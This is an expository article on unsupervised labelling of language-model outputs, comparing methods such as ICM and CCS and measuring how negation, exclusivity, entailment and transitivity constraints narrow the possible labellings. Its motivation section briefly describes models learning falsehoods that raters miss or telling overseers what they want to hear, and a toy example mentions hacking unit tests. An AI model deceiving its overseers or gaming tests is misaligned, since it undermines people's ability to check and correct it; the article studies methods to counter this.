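# Choosing logical constraints for unsupervised labelling: negation, exclusivity, transitivity and entailment

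## How examples are labelled without an answer key, and what logic adds

Unsupervised labelling is the task of sorting statements into true and false without being given the correct answers. A statement, or example, might be that a worked solution to an arithmetic problem is right, or that one reply to a user is more helpful than another. A labelling assigns True or False to every example in the set. Methods in this field score a labelling by how well its labels fit together, in the hope that correct labels fit together better than incorrect ones.

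How well labels fit together is partly a matter of logic. If two solutions to the same arithmetic problem end in different numbers, a reader knows without doing the arithmetic that they cannot both be right. A logical constraint is a rule like this about which combinations of labels related examples can have. The rest of the fit comes from a language model, which assigns higher probability to some combinations of labels than to others.

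### Why label this way at all

Language models usually learn a task by imitating answers that people wrote, or by being rewarded for answers that people rate highly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe how both methods can go wrong. A model that imitates human text also learns common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for looking truthful can learn to write falsehoods that its raters miss. They expect that making models bigger won't fix this, because the fault lies in what the training rewards. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, worry more about models that outperform people. Once human checkers can no longer follow a model's work, training on their judgements may teach it to tell them what they want to hear.

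The alternative is to draw on what a pretrained model has already learned. A model is pretrained by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model is also capable of in-context learning, which means that labelled examples in its prompt shift its prediction for a further example to match. So for any example, given any set of labels on the others, the model assigns a probability that the label is True. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "unsupervised elicitation" for methods that bring out such abilities without any correct labels.

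Base models already have much of the ability that labelled examples bring out. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with randomly chosen labels into the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement that many correctly labelled examples bring over a prompt with no examples. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so most of that gain must come from the examples showing the model what kind of task it is.

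Two methods recur throughout the subject, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced, turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair by writing it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing each version, and then searches for a direction in activation space along which the two versions have opposite truth values. ICM, which dates from 2025, searches over the labels themselves.

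### The ICM score

ICM gives each labelling y a score with two parts:

U(y) = α · P(y) − I(y)

I(y) is the number of conflicts, meaning places where the labels break a logical constraint. P(y) is mutual predictability, and the coefficient α sets how much it weighs against the conflicts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts each label when shown all the others:

P(y) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples with their labels)

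Each term of the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels, followed by xᵢ. The logarithm is zero if that probability is 1 and strongly negative if it is close to 0. A labelling does well on P when no label is improbable given the other labelled examples. Wen and colleagues describe this as pushing all the labels towards a single concept that makes sense to the model.

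They use only a few simple constraints. Two different candidate answers to the same question cannot both be correct, and if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

The number of possible labellings doubles with every added example, so scoring them all is impractical. ICM starts with a handful of randomly labelled examples. It then proposes a label for one example at a time, repairs any conflict this creates and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. The procedure draws on simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes that lower the score early on and fewer later, which helps it recover from a bad start. ICM seems fairly robust to bad starts. On one benchmark, starting from labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

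But the search is slow, because each decision requires predicting all the labels assigned so far. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the total work therefore grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end processors.

### Why predictability alone can reward one answer for everything

A constant labelling, which gives every example the same label, is almost always wrong but can be extremely predictable. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a related method, which picks the labels with the highest joint probability under the model. The optimisation could collapse to a single answer for all inputs, because when every input in the context is followed by the same answer, the model gives that answer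 a high probability for the next input.

Take an invented set of 100 examples that form 50 pairs, where exactly one member of each pair is true. If every example is labelled True, suppose the model predicts each label from the other 99 with probability 0.99. Under the correct labelling, suppose that probability is 0.8. In base-2 logarithms, the constant labelling has a mutual predictability of about −1.5 and the correct one about −32. Mutual predictability alone therefore strongly favours the constant labelling, even though half its labels are wrong.

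The constant labelling has conflicts in all 50 pairs and the correct labelling has none. Subtracting these conflicts with α set to 1 gives scores of −51.5 and −32, so the correct labelling now scores higher. The constant labelling would win again if α were above roughly 1.6, but ICM also repairs conflicts, so it does not rely on the subtraction alone.

Gadetsky and colleagues use no logic to stop the method from giving every example the same label. They add a term that rewards spreading the answers evenly over the whole set. This takes little computation and needs no knowledge of how the examples relate to each other, but it assumes the answers are roughly balanced. If nearly all the examples are true, the term favours wrong labels. Requiring two particular examples to have different labels also rules out a single label for everything, and what those two examples claim justifies the requirement.

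The constraints matter more on some datasets than on others. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, ICM did only moderately worse without them, because the search rarely drifted towards giving every example the same label. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two replies people preferred, the search without constraints almost always collapsed in this way. This suggests that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's accuracy when the search doesn't collapse, and that the constraints mainly help by preventing collapse.

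Shrivastava and colleagues put more weight on logic. They tried the ingredients of ICM separately in much simpler algorithms and found that the most useful were enforcing consistency and bootstrapping, which means feeding a model's predictions from one round back as labelled examples in the next. Their algorithms never optimise mutual predictability directly, which is probably why consistency matters more in them.

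### Four statements, four survivors

A tiny dataset makes the division of labour visible. It has four examples:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program; to hack them is to make them pass without doing the job.) There are sixteen ways to label four examples. Statements 1 and 2 are opposite comparisons and must get different labels, and so must 3 and 4. Strictly, "they cannot both be true" would still let both be false, so the requirement that they differ also assumes that there are no ties. With that assumption, four labellings survive:

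| 1: lying | 2: honesty | 3: hacking tests | 4: correct code | What the labels favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | honesty and correct code |
| True | False | True | False | lying and hacked tests |
| False | True | True | False | honesty and hacked tests |
| True | False | False | True | lying and correct code |

These four all have zero conflicts under the constraints, so the second part of the score is the same for each and their ranking depends only on mutual predictability.

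The last two rows score worse because their labels predict each other badly. A model trained on a lot of human writing tends to give honesty and correct code the same label for harmlessness, so if the prompt labels honesty as more harmless, the model gives a low probability to hacked tests having that label too. The second row is the first with True and False swapped everywhere, and its labels are consistent with each other if "more harmless" is read as "more harmful". No logical constraint in the example separates these two rows. The second scores worse than the first only because the model, based on the usual meaning of "harmless", gives True a higher probability than False for statements 2 and 4.

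The method therefore needs a model with the right expectations. Wen and colleagues give the example of a person with a quirky preference for poems about the sun. ICM does no better than chance on this preference, because the concept is not salient to the pretrained model. Adding logical constraints would not help, because "Poem A is better than poem B" and its reverse exclude each other whatever the person likes.

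### What mutual predictability approximates

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical account of why labels that predict each other tend to be correct. It is based on a quantity called coherence, the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. Coherence is computed by putting the examples in some order and adding up the log probability of each label given the labels before it. The order makes no difference if the model's probabilities obey the chain rule, though real language models obey it only approximately.

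The two formulas differ only in that coherence conditions each label on the labels before it, while mutual predictability conditions each label on all the others.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate joint probability with sauces. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never have it and are split equally among four combinations at 17.5% each, one of which is mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries. Someone guessing the burger sauce alone would choose mustard (35%) over mayonnaise (30%). But the most probable pair is mayonnaise on both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Mutual predictability is also higher for mayonnaise on both. Each mayonnaise choice makes the other certain, so the log probabilities total 0, while mustard and ketchup each give the other a probability of one half, for a total of −2.

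Mutual predictability and coherence can disagree. Suppose only 1% of people are mayonnaise enthusiasts and the other 99% are divided equally among the four combinations. The mutual predictability of mayonnaise twice is still a perfect 0, but its coherence drops to about −6.6, well below the −2.0 of mustard with ketchup. Any set of answers that support each other completely has perfect mutual predictability, however improbable the set is as a whole.

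The constant labelling benefits from this. Joint probability at least penalises its first few labels, before the pattern is established, but over a large set that penalty can be too small to matter. The collapse that Gadetsky and colleagues guard against happened with a joint objective.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the two quantities are close when the context is saturated, meaning that the model has already seen so many labelled examples that more would barely change its predictions. They compare this to pseudo-likelihood, a standard method in statistical physics that replaces a joint probability with a set of local conditional ones. The context may not be saturated for a given model and dataset, and Qiu and colleagues do not bound the error when it isn't.

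Their account also links coherence to compression. A labelling's coherence is the negative of the number of bits needed to describe it using the model's probabilities, so more coherent labellings have shorter descriptions. They prove that when some correct labels are also available, penalising description length under a good pretrained model optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They acknowledge that this is weaker than showing that the method works best in practice, and they have not run that comparison.

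A search for coherence might settle on answers that are coherent but false, and their response to this worry matters more for the choice of constraints. They reply that pretraining has already made most such sets of answers improbable. This reply holds only if the correct answers are more coherent, under the model, than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, they accept that the search may end in a consistent set of wrong answers.

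### How well it works

The main test of ICM is to fine-tune (further train) models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family on ICM's labels and measure their accuracy on new examples. This is compared with the same training on the benchmark's own labels, which are "golden" labels, taken as correct, for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and human preference judgements for Alpaca. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, here with candidate solutions to mark as right or wrong. The last column gives the accuracy of CCS using the most favourable layer of the network.

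| Benchmark | Benchmark's own labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM scores within about a point of the golden labels on the first two benchmarks and beats the human labels on the third. It also beats labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model with extensive human-supervised training, on all three. The gap between ICM and CCS suggests how well simple consistency works without mutual predictability, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

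These results are strong for a method that sees no labels, but there are several reasons to be cautious about them. The TruthfulQA figure benefits from a consistency rule that used the correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. They report that other researchers had similar trouble. Their own combination of bootstrapping and consistency, which needs far less computation, recovered 91% to 99% of the benefit of fine-tuning on golden labels, so matching golden labels on these benchmarks is not very hard. When they used training sets of around 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten more percentage points, while their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing.

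The benchmarks are also easy for such methods. Canavan and colleagues note that standard test sets tend to have about as many true examples as false ones, contain only questions with a definite answer, and lack any feature more salient to the model than truth. They built datasets without these properties, and none of the techniques they tried worked reliably on them.

### Which relations to impose

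Even a method with no answer key needs people to describe the task, and the constraints are part of that description. A person can specify that two answers exclude each other without knowing which is right, but the exclusion itself must be correct. ICM's constraints are simple partly because finer relations among thousands of examples are difficult to work out, but more constraints are available in principle. A statement has a negation, a set of rival answers may contain exactly one correct answer or none, comparisons may form an order, and some claims follow from others. Which of these relations to impose on a given task depends on which wrong labellings each one excludes, which it still allows, and when it would force a wrong label onto an example that the model had right.

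## Counting the labellings that each constraint leaves open

A set of n examples has 2ⁿ possible labellings. A logical constraint rules out some of these, and a stronger constraint rules out a larger share.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, express this strength in bits. They define the informativeness of a constraint F as

I(F) = −log₂ (number of surviving labellings ÷ number of all labellings)

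A constraint has 1 bit of informativeness if half the labellings satisfy it, 2 bits if a quarter do, and one more bit for each further halving. A constraint that every labelling satisfies has 0 bits.

Richardson and colleagues needed this measure because they were testing whether language models' predictions obey relations such as negation, and a model can satisfy an easy relation by luck. The share of labellings that a constraint leaves open is the probability that coin-flip labels would satisfy it. Coin flips satisfy "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" three times in four, but they give a statement and its negation opposite labels only half the time. The researchers therefore subtract the chance rate from a model's score and divide by the largest possible gain over chance. A score of 80% becomes 0.2 for the dog rule and 0.6 for negation. The same correction is worth making whenever someone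 reports that a labelling satisfies most of its constraints.

They also prove two propositions about the measure. Suppose F is stronger than G, meaning that every labelling that satisfies F also satisfies G. For example, "exactly one of these four answers is right" is stronger than "at most one of them is right". The first proposition is that F is at least as informative as G, because no more labellings satisfy F than G. The second is that F is no easier to satisfy, because whatever probabilities a model gives to the labellings, the total for those that satisfy F can't exceed the total for those that satisfy G.

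The other proposition is that a constraint on n examples has at most n bits if at least one labelling satisfies it. It has exactly n bits only if a single labelling satisfies it, as with a complete answer key.

### What each relation leaves open

A statement and its negation have four possible labellings, and only the two that give them different labels satisfy the constraint. Requiring at most one of k rival answers to be True allows k + 1 labellings, one where no answer is True and k where a single answer is. Requiring exactly one to be True rules out the labelling where none is, which leaves k.

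An entailment fails only when the premise is True and the conclusion is False, so it allows three of the four possible labellings. A single transitivity rule has two premises, "A beats B" and "B beats C", and the conclusion "A beats C". It fails only when both premises are True and the conclusion is False, so it allows seven of the eight possible labellings.

| Relation | Survivors | Bits | Does all-True survive? | Does all-False survive? | Does flipping a survivor give another survivor? |
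|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | 2 of 4 | 1 | No | No | Always |
| At most one of k answers (k ≥ 2) | k + 1 of 2ᵏ | k − log₂(k + 1) | No | Yes | Only if k = 2 and one answer is True |
| Exactly one of k answers (k ≥ 2) | k of 2ᵏ | k − log₂ k | No | No | Always if k = 2, never if k ≥ 3 |
| Entailment | 3 of 4 | 0.415 | Yes | Yes | Only if both labels are the same |
| Transitivity, one rule | 7 of 8 | 0.193 | Yes | Yes | Unless the conclusion alone is True |

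Asymmetry is the "at most one" constraint applied to two statements, "A beats B" and "B beats A". For a question with four candidate answers, "at most one" leaves 5 of 16 labellings (removing 1.68 bits) and "exactly one" leaves 4 of 16 (removing 2 bits).

Rules with more premises are weaker, because they apply in fewer cases. A rule with three premises and one conclusion has about 0.09 bits of information, and one with nine premises has about 0.0014. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) worked out the same sequence for sentences of the form "P or Q or R" in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*.

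The last three columns are there because a search is especially likely to end in a constant or flipped labelling. Wen and colleagues rely on constraints to exclude constant labellings, but the number of bits is a poor guide to whether a constraint will do that. Entailment and "at most one of two" are equally informative, since each removes one labelling in four, but only the latter excludes a constant labelling, the all-True one. With ten rival answers, moving from "at most one" to "exactly one" adds only 0.14 bits but excludes the all-False labelling.

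In an extreme case, a rule that 100 examples cannot all have the same label removes only two of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ labellings, so its informativeness is practically zero. But those two are the labellings most likely to score well on mutual predictability despite being wrong.

The name "mutual exclusivity" can also mislead. Richardson and colleagues use it to mean that exactly one of two statements is True, which is why they give it a full bit. Their example pairs "Paris is in Germany" with "Paris is in France", and one of these is true. "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in Spain" also exclude each other, but both are false, so only the "at most one" constraint holds, which gives 0.415 bits.

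### When bits add up

If two constraints concern separate examples, their bits add. Any labelling allowed by the first can be combined with any labelling allowed by the second, so the shares of labellings they leave open multiply and the logarithms of those shares add. In the earlier set of 50 pairs, where exactly one member of each pair is True, each pair contributes 1 bit, for a total of 50. This still leaves 2⁵⁰ labellings, or about a quadrillion.

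When constraints share examples, the total can be lower than the sum, equal to it or higher:

- "a and b have different labels" has 1 bit and "a and b are not both True" has 0.415. Together they have 1 bit, because the first already implies the second.
- "a and b have different labels" and "b and c have different labels" have 1 bit each. They share b, but two of eight labellings survive, which is exactly 2 bits.
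- Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe two sentences about 64 possible states, each of which allows 32 of them. Only one state is on both lists, so two sentences of 1 bit each have 6 bits together.

The bits from two constraints add exactly when the share of labellings that satisfy both equals the product of the shares that satisfy each one. This always holds when the constraints involve separate examples, but it can also hold when they share examples.

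Adding a constraint can also rule out every labelling. For example, no labelling is possible if a, b and c must all have different labels, because there are only two labels for three examples.

When no constraint connects two groups of examples, the labels in one group don't restrict the labels in the other. Swapping the labels in one of the 50 pairs, for example, creates no conflict in any other pair, so a labelling with 25 pairs right and 25 reversed is as consistent as the correct one.

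Some constraints only require two examples to have the same label or different labels. When such constraints connect a group of examples without contradicting each other, labelling one example determines the rest, so the group has exactly two possible labellings. With g groups, 2ᵍ labellings remain. Another 49 such constraints could link the 50 pairs into a single group. The total would then be 99 bits, leaving only the correct labelling and the one with every label flipped.

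Coverage also matters for constant labellings. A single negation pair in a set of 100 examples rules out both constant labellings. But if it is the only constraint, the search can satisfy it by labelling one member of the pair False and everything else True, which is hardly better than a constant labelling.

Counting all labellings as equally likely also has a drawback, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed in their own version of the measure. With equal weights, observing past cases, however many, doesn't change what one should expect of the next. In a labelling problem, one example's label therefore gives no information about another's unless a constraint connects them, and mutual predictability supplies the connections that the constraints leave out.

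Counting by hand works for small groups and for groups that don't overlap, but in general it is much harder. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies systems that combine a neural network with explicit logical rules, and counts the unintended ways the network can satisfy the rules. This counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The paper traces the unintended solutions to symmetries in the constraints. Swapping True and False is a simple example.

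### When logic alone fixes a label

Logic fixes the label of an example only if every surviving labelling agrees on it. Consider two statements about an unknown whole number n:

- a: n is even.
- b: n(n + 1) is even.

If a is True then b is True, because an even number times any integer is even. If a is False then n + 1 is even, so b is again True. Each rule allows three of the four labellings, and neither fixes b on its own. The first rule excludes the labelling where a is True and b is False, and the second excludes the one where both are False. Together they leave two labellings, in which b is True and a can be either True or False.

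The two rules have 0.415 bits each but a full bit together, so this is another case where the total exceeds the sum.

Computer scientists use the term "backbone" for the labels that a set of constraints fixes. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) gives a way to test whether a label b is fixed without listing every labelling that satisfies the constraints. The test is to check whether any labelling satisfies all the constraints with b True, and then whether any does with b False. If exactly one check finds a labelling, the constraints fix b. A SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy a formula, can do both checks.

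*A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (2026) describes a way to find which labels are fixed with less work. The method starts from one surviving labelling and looks for another in which a chosen label is reversed. If one exists, then none of the labels on which the two labellings differ is fixed.

Many cases can be settled from the table of relations, without any search. If the all-True and all-False labellings both satisfy the constraints, no label is fixed, because they differ on every example. Any number of entailment and transitivity rules therefore fix no labels, as long as their premises and conclusions are all plain examples rather than negations. The all-False labelling also satisfies every "at most one" constraint, so adding such constraints to these rules can force an example to be False, but never True. For instance, if a entails b, and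 a and b can't both be True, then a must be False.

Negation pairs alone don't determine any example's label either, however many pairs there are. If a labelling satisfies the constraints and marks a given example True, reversing every label gives another labelling that satisfies them and marks that example False.

Fixing a label as True takes a mixture of relations. Suppose we add "n is odd" to the even-number case as a third example, c. The constraints are then one negation pair (a and c) and two entailments (a entails b, and c entails b). The negation pair excludes labelling all three True or all three False. The entailments exclude the flips of the two labellings that remain, and b is True in both.

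By itself, an "exactly one" constraint on three or more answers excludes both constant labellings and the flip of every labelling it allows. It doesn't fix any answer's label, because each answer is True in one of the remaining labellings and False in the others. If another constraint requires the first two of three answers to have opposite labels, one of those two must be True, so the third is False.

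### A precedent in epistemology

Coherence theories in epistemology hold that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, made this precise enough to compute. In their model, a person can accept or reject each claim in a set. A positive constraint between two claims is satisfied when the person accepts both or rejects both, and a negative constraint is satisfied when the person accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the score W of a division into accepted and rejected claims is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies. The most coherent division has the highest W.

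If "accepted" means True, a negative constraint is a negation constraint and a positive constraint requires equal labels. Each allows two of the four possible labellings of a pair, so each has 1 bit. Thagard and Verbeurgt count entailment as a source of positive constraints, but a positive constraint is stronger than entailment. For a poodle, "it is a golden retriever" is False and "it is a dog" is True, which respects the entailment but breaks the positive constraint. This does limited harm, because breaking a constraint doesn't rule out a division into accepted and rejected claims. The division only loses that constraint's weight.

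Swapping accepted and rejected everywhere leaves W the same, for any claims and weights. Two accepted claims become two rejected ones, which satisfies a positive constraint just as well, and a pair with one of each still has one of each. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in the textbook chapter *Coherence*, call this the symmetry property and think it makes the model implausible as an account of belief. By this measure, someone who reversed all their beliefs, and now held that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, would be as coherent as before.

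An example adapted from Thagard and Verbeurgt shows what the symmetry does. There are two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, and two observations, O1 and O2. H1 explains both observations, while H2 explains only O2. Suppose the rivalry has weight 2 and each of the three explanations has weight 1. No division can satisfy all four constraints, because O2 has a positive link to both rivals. The best possible score is 4 out of 5, and four divisions reach it:

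| Accepted claims | Score W | W plus 1 for each accepted observation |
|---|---|---|
| H1, O1, O2 | 4 | 6 |
| H2 | 4 | 4 |
| H1, O1 | 4 | 5 |
| H2, O2 | 4 | 5 |

The first row is what most people would conclude. The second row reverses every label, marking both observations as false and the hypothesis that explained less as true. The two rows are equally good on W alone.

Thagard and Verbeurgt break the tie by favouring observations. They prefer a "discriminating" version, which favours certain claims but can still reject them if they fit badly with everything else, to a "foundational" one, which accepts those claims outright. Blokpoel and van Rooij formalise the discriminating version as a bonus for each favoured claim that the division accepts. With a bonus of 1 per observation, the sensible division scores 6 and no other scores above 5. Most influential coherence theories also give a special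 role to beliefs close to experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

The bonus helps only in groups of claims that contain an observation. If a group has no observation and no constraint connects it to the rest, swapping its labels still leaves the total unchanged. Each of the 50 unconnected pairs would therefore need its own observation.

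A labelling method has no observations, so it has to use the model's expectations to choose among the labellings that the constraints leave open, as in the earlier example about honesty and unit tests. Thagard and Verbeurgt trust observations because the world helps to cause them. A model's expectations come from what people have written, so they provide weaker support.

Their scheme also cannot express some helpful constraints, such as "exactly one of these three answers is True", because it handles only relations between two claims at a time, as they acknowledge. The exactly-one constraint excludes every flip, which no set of same-or-different constraints between pairs can do.

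### Informative constraints can be wrong

Informativeness measures how much a constraint excludes, whether or not the correct labelling is among the exclusions. An answer key with every answer wrong has as many bits as the correct one. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state that information in their sense doesn't imply truth. A false sentence that rules out many possibilities is highly informative, and a self-contradictory one, which they call "too informative to be true", has infinitely many bits.

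A constraint that the correct labels break can look better by this count than one they satisfy. Suppose a question has four candidate answers and all of them are wrong, so the correct labelling is all-False. "At most one is True" leaves 5 of the 16 possible labellings open, including the correct one, which gives it 1.68 bits. "Exactly one is True" leaves 4 open, which gives it 2 bits. The extra 0.32 bits come entirely from excluding the correct labelling.

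Applying a constraint to more questions gives more bits but also raises the risk of ruling out the correct labelling. Suppose there are 50 questions with four candidate answers each, and each question independently has a 95% chance of having exactly one right candidate. Imposing "exactly one" on every question gives 100 bits, but the correct labelling survives only if the assumption holds for all 50, which has a probability of about 8%. On average the assumption fails for two or three questions, and a search that can't break constraints must give each of these at least one wrong label.

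## Negation: a statement and its opposite

With n unconnected negation pairs, 2ⁿ labellings satisfy the constraints, and only one of them is correct. CCS imposes no other logical relation, so it is a good test of how well negation works by itself.

### How CCS works

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the contrast pair consists of x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". For each text, the model's activations at the last token form a vector φ(x), typically with thousands of entries.

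The two vectors differ mainly because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. They also rescale the vectors, which matters less. From here on, φ(x) means the normalised vector.

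A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, then converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function that takes large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

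- consistency loss = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is a soft version of the negation constraint, and it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Used alone, it is also zero for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. The confidence loss alone is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for every statement, which labels both members of each pair false. Adding the two losses removes both solutions.

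| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the best that a probe can do if it outputs the same number for everything.

To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and compares the result with 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, simplify this rule. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), and because the sigmoid is increasing, this happens exactly when

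θ · (φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)) > 0

The offset cancels, so only the difference between the two vectors matters. Each question gets exactly one answer whatever θ is, so the final labels satisfy the negation constraint on every pair, even with a direction picked at random. The two losses therefore affect only which direction is selected, not whether the labels are consistent.

### How accurate it is

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly was 67.2% accurate after calibration, which shifts the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. A supervised probe, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points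 compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of direct prompting on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover what the model knew even when its outputs were wrong, but Burns and colleagues note that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model simply by being unusual.

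CCS is now mostly used as a baseline for other methods. It scored 10 to 28 points below ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced ICM, and Canavan and colleagues were still using CCS for comparison in 2026.

### Two theorems about the loss

The case for CCS depended on the idea that truth has a structure few other features in a model share. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved two theorems that undercut this argument.

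The first theorem is that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) achieves this loss.

1. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0.
2. One of the outputs is 0, so the confidence loss is 0.
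3. Both losses are squares and can't be negative, so a total of 0 is optimal.
4. The averaged prediction is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))], which equals h(q).

This probe outputs "Yes" for exactly the questions with an even number of letters, and CCS gives it the same loss as a probe that tracks the truth. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach this loss. The theorem restates the count of 2ⁿ surviving labellings in terms of losses. Each way of choosing one member from every pair corresponds to some property h, and all of these choices have the same loss.

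The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any trained probe p and any other set of answers g, there is a probe with exactly the same loss as p that gives the answers g.

The proof uses a slightly different confidence loss. The original version looks only for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, which biases the probe downwards for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with the square of the smallest of four numbers: p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The new probe leaves both outputs alone on every question where p already agrees with g. Where they disagree, it replaces each output with 1 minus that output. On those questions:

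1. The quantity inside the consistency loss becomes (1 − p(x⁺)) + (1 − p(x⁻)) − 1, which is the old quantity with its sign reversed. Its square is unchanged.
2. The four numbers in the confidence loss are the same four in a different order, so their minimum is unchanged.
3. The averaged prediction becomes 1 minus its old value, so the answer flips (unless it was exactly 0.5).

For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 mean "Yes". Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer to "No", and the loss is 0.02 in both cases.

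The theorem does not depend on the correction. With the original confidence loss, this replacement would change the total from 0.05 to 0.02. But swapping the two outputs, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.9, also flips the answer, and it leaves the total unchanged because both original losses are symmetric in x⁺ and x⁻.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these proofs. The arbitrary probes exist, but training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. Which probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation procedure, and it could still be the one for truth. The theorems show only that the loss is no reason to expect that. The dispute therefore depends on the empirical question of how many features other than truth models represent prominently and in a form that a linear probe can use. There are at least some, since the probes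 in the same paper often tracked irrelevant text that the researchers had inserted.

### What a linear probe can express

For small datasets, linear probes can express nearly all of the 2ⁿ labellings, so restricting the search to linear probes does little to narrow the choice.

The answer to question i depends only on the sign of θ · uᵢ, where uᵢ = φ(xᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ⁻). If the vectors u₁, …, uₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any numbers c₁, …, cₙ there is a direction θ with θ · uᵢ = cᵢ for every i. We can therefore get any set of answers by choosing a positive cᵢ for each "Yes" and a negative cᵢ for each "No".

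Normalisation slightly limits this freedom. After subtracting the averages, the vectors uᵢ in the training set add up to zero, so the numbers cᵢ do too and can't all be positive or all negative. A probe therefore can't assign "Yes" to every training question, or "No" to every one. If the vectors have no other dependency, the other 2ⁿ − 2 sets of answers are all possible.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains that low loss requires a flat boundary (a hyperplane) that passes between the two vectors of every pair, at an equal distance from both, so getting the signs right is not enough. A probe can find such a boundary for any mixture of "Yes" and "No" answers if the 2n vectors from n pairs have no linear dependencies except the two that normalisation creates. With 4,096-dimensional activations, this is possible for up to about 2,000 pairs,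 and many experiments use fewer.

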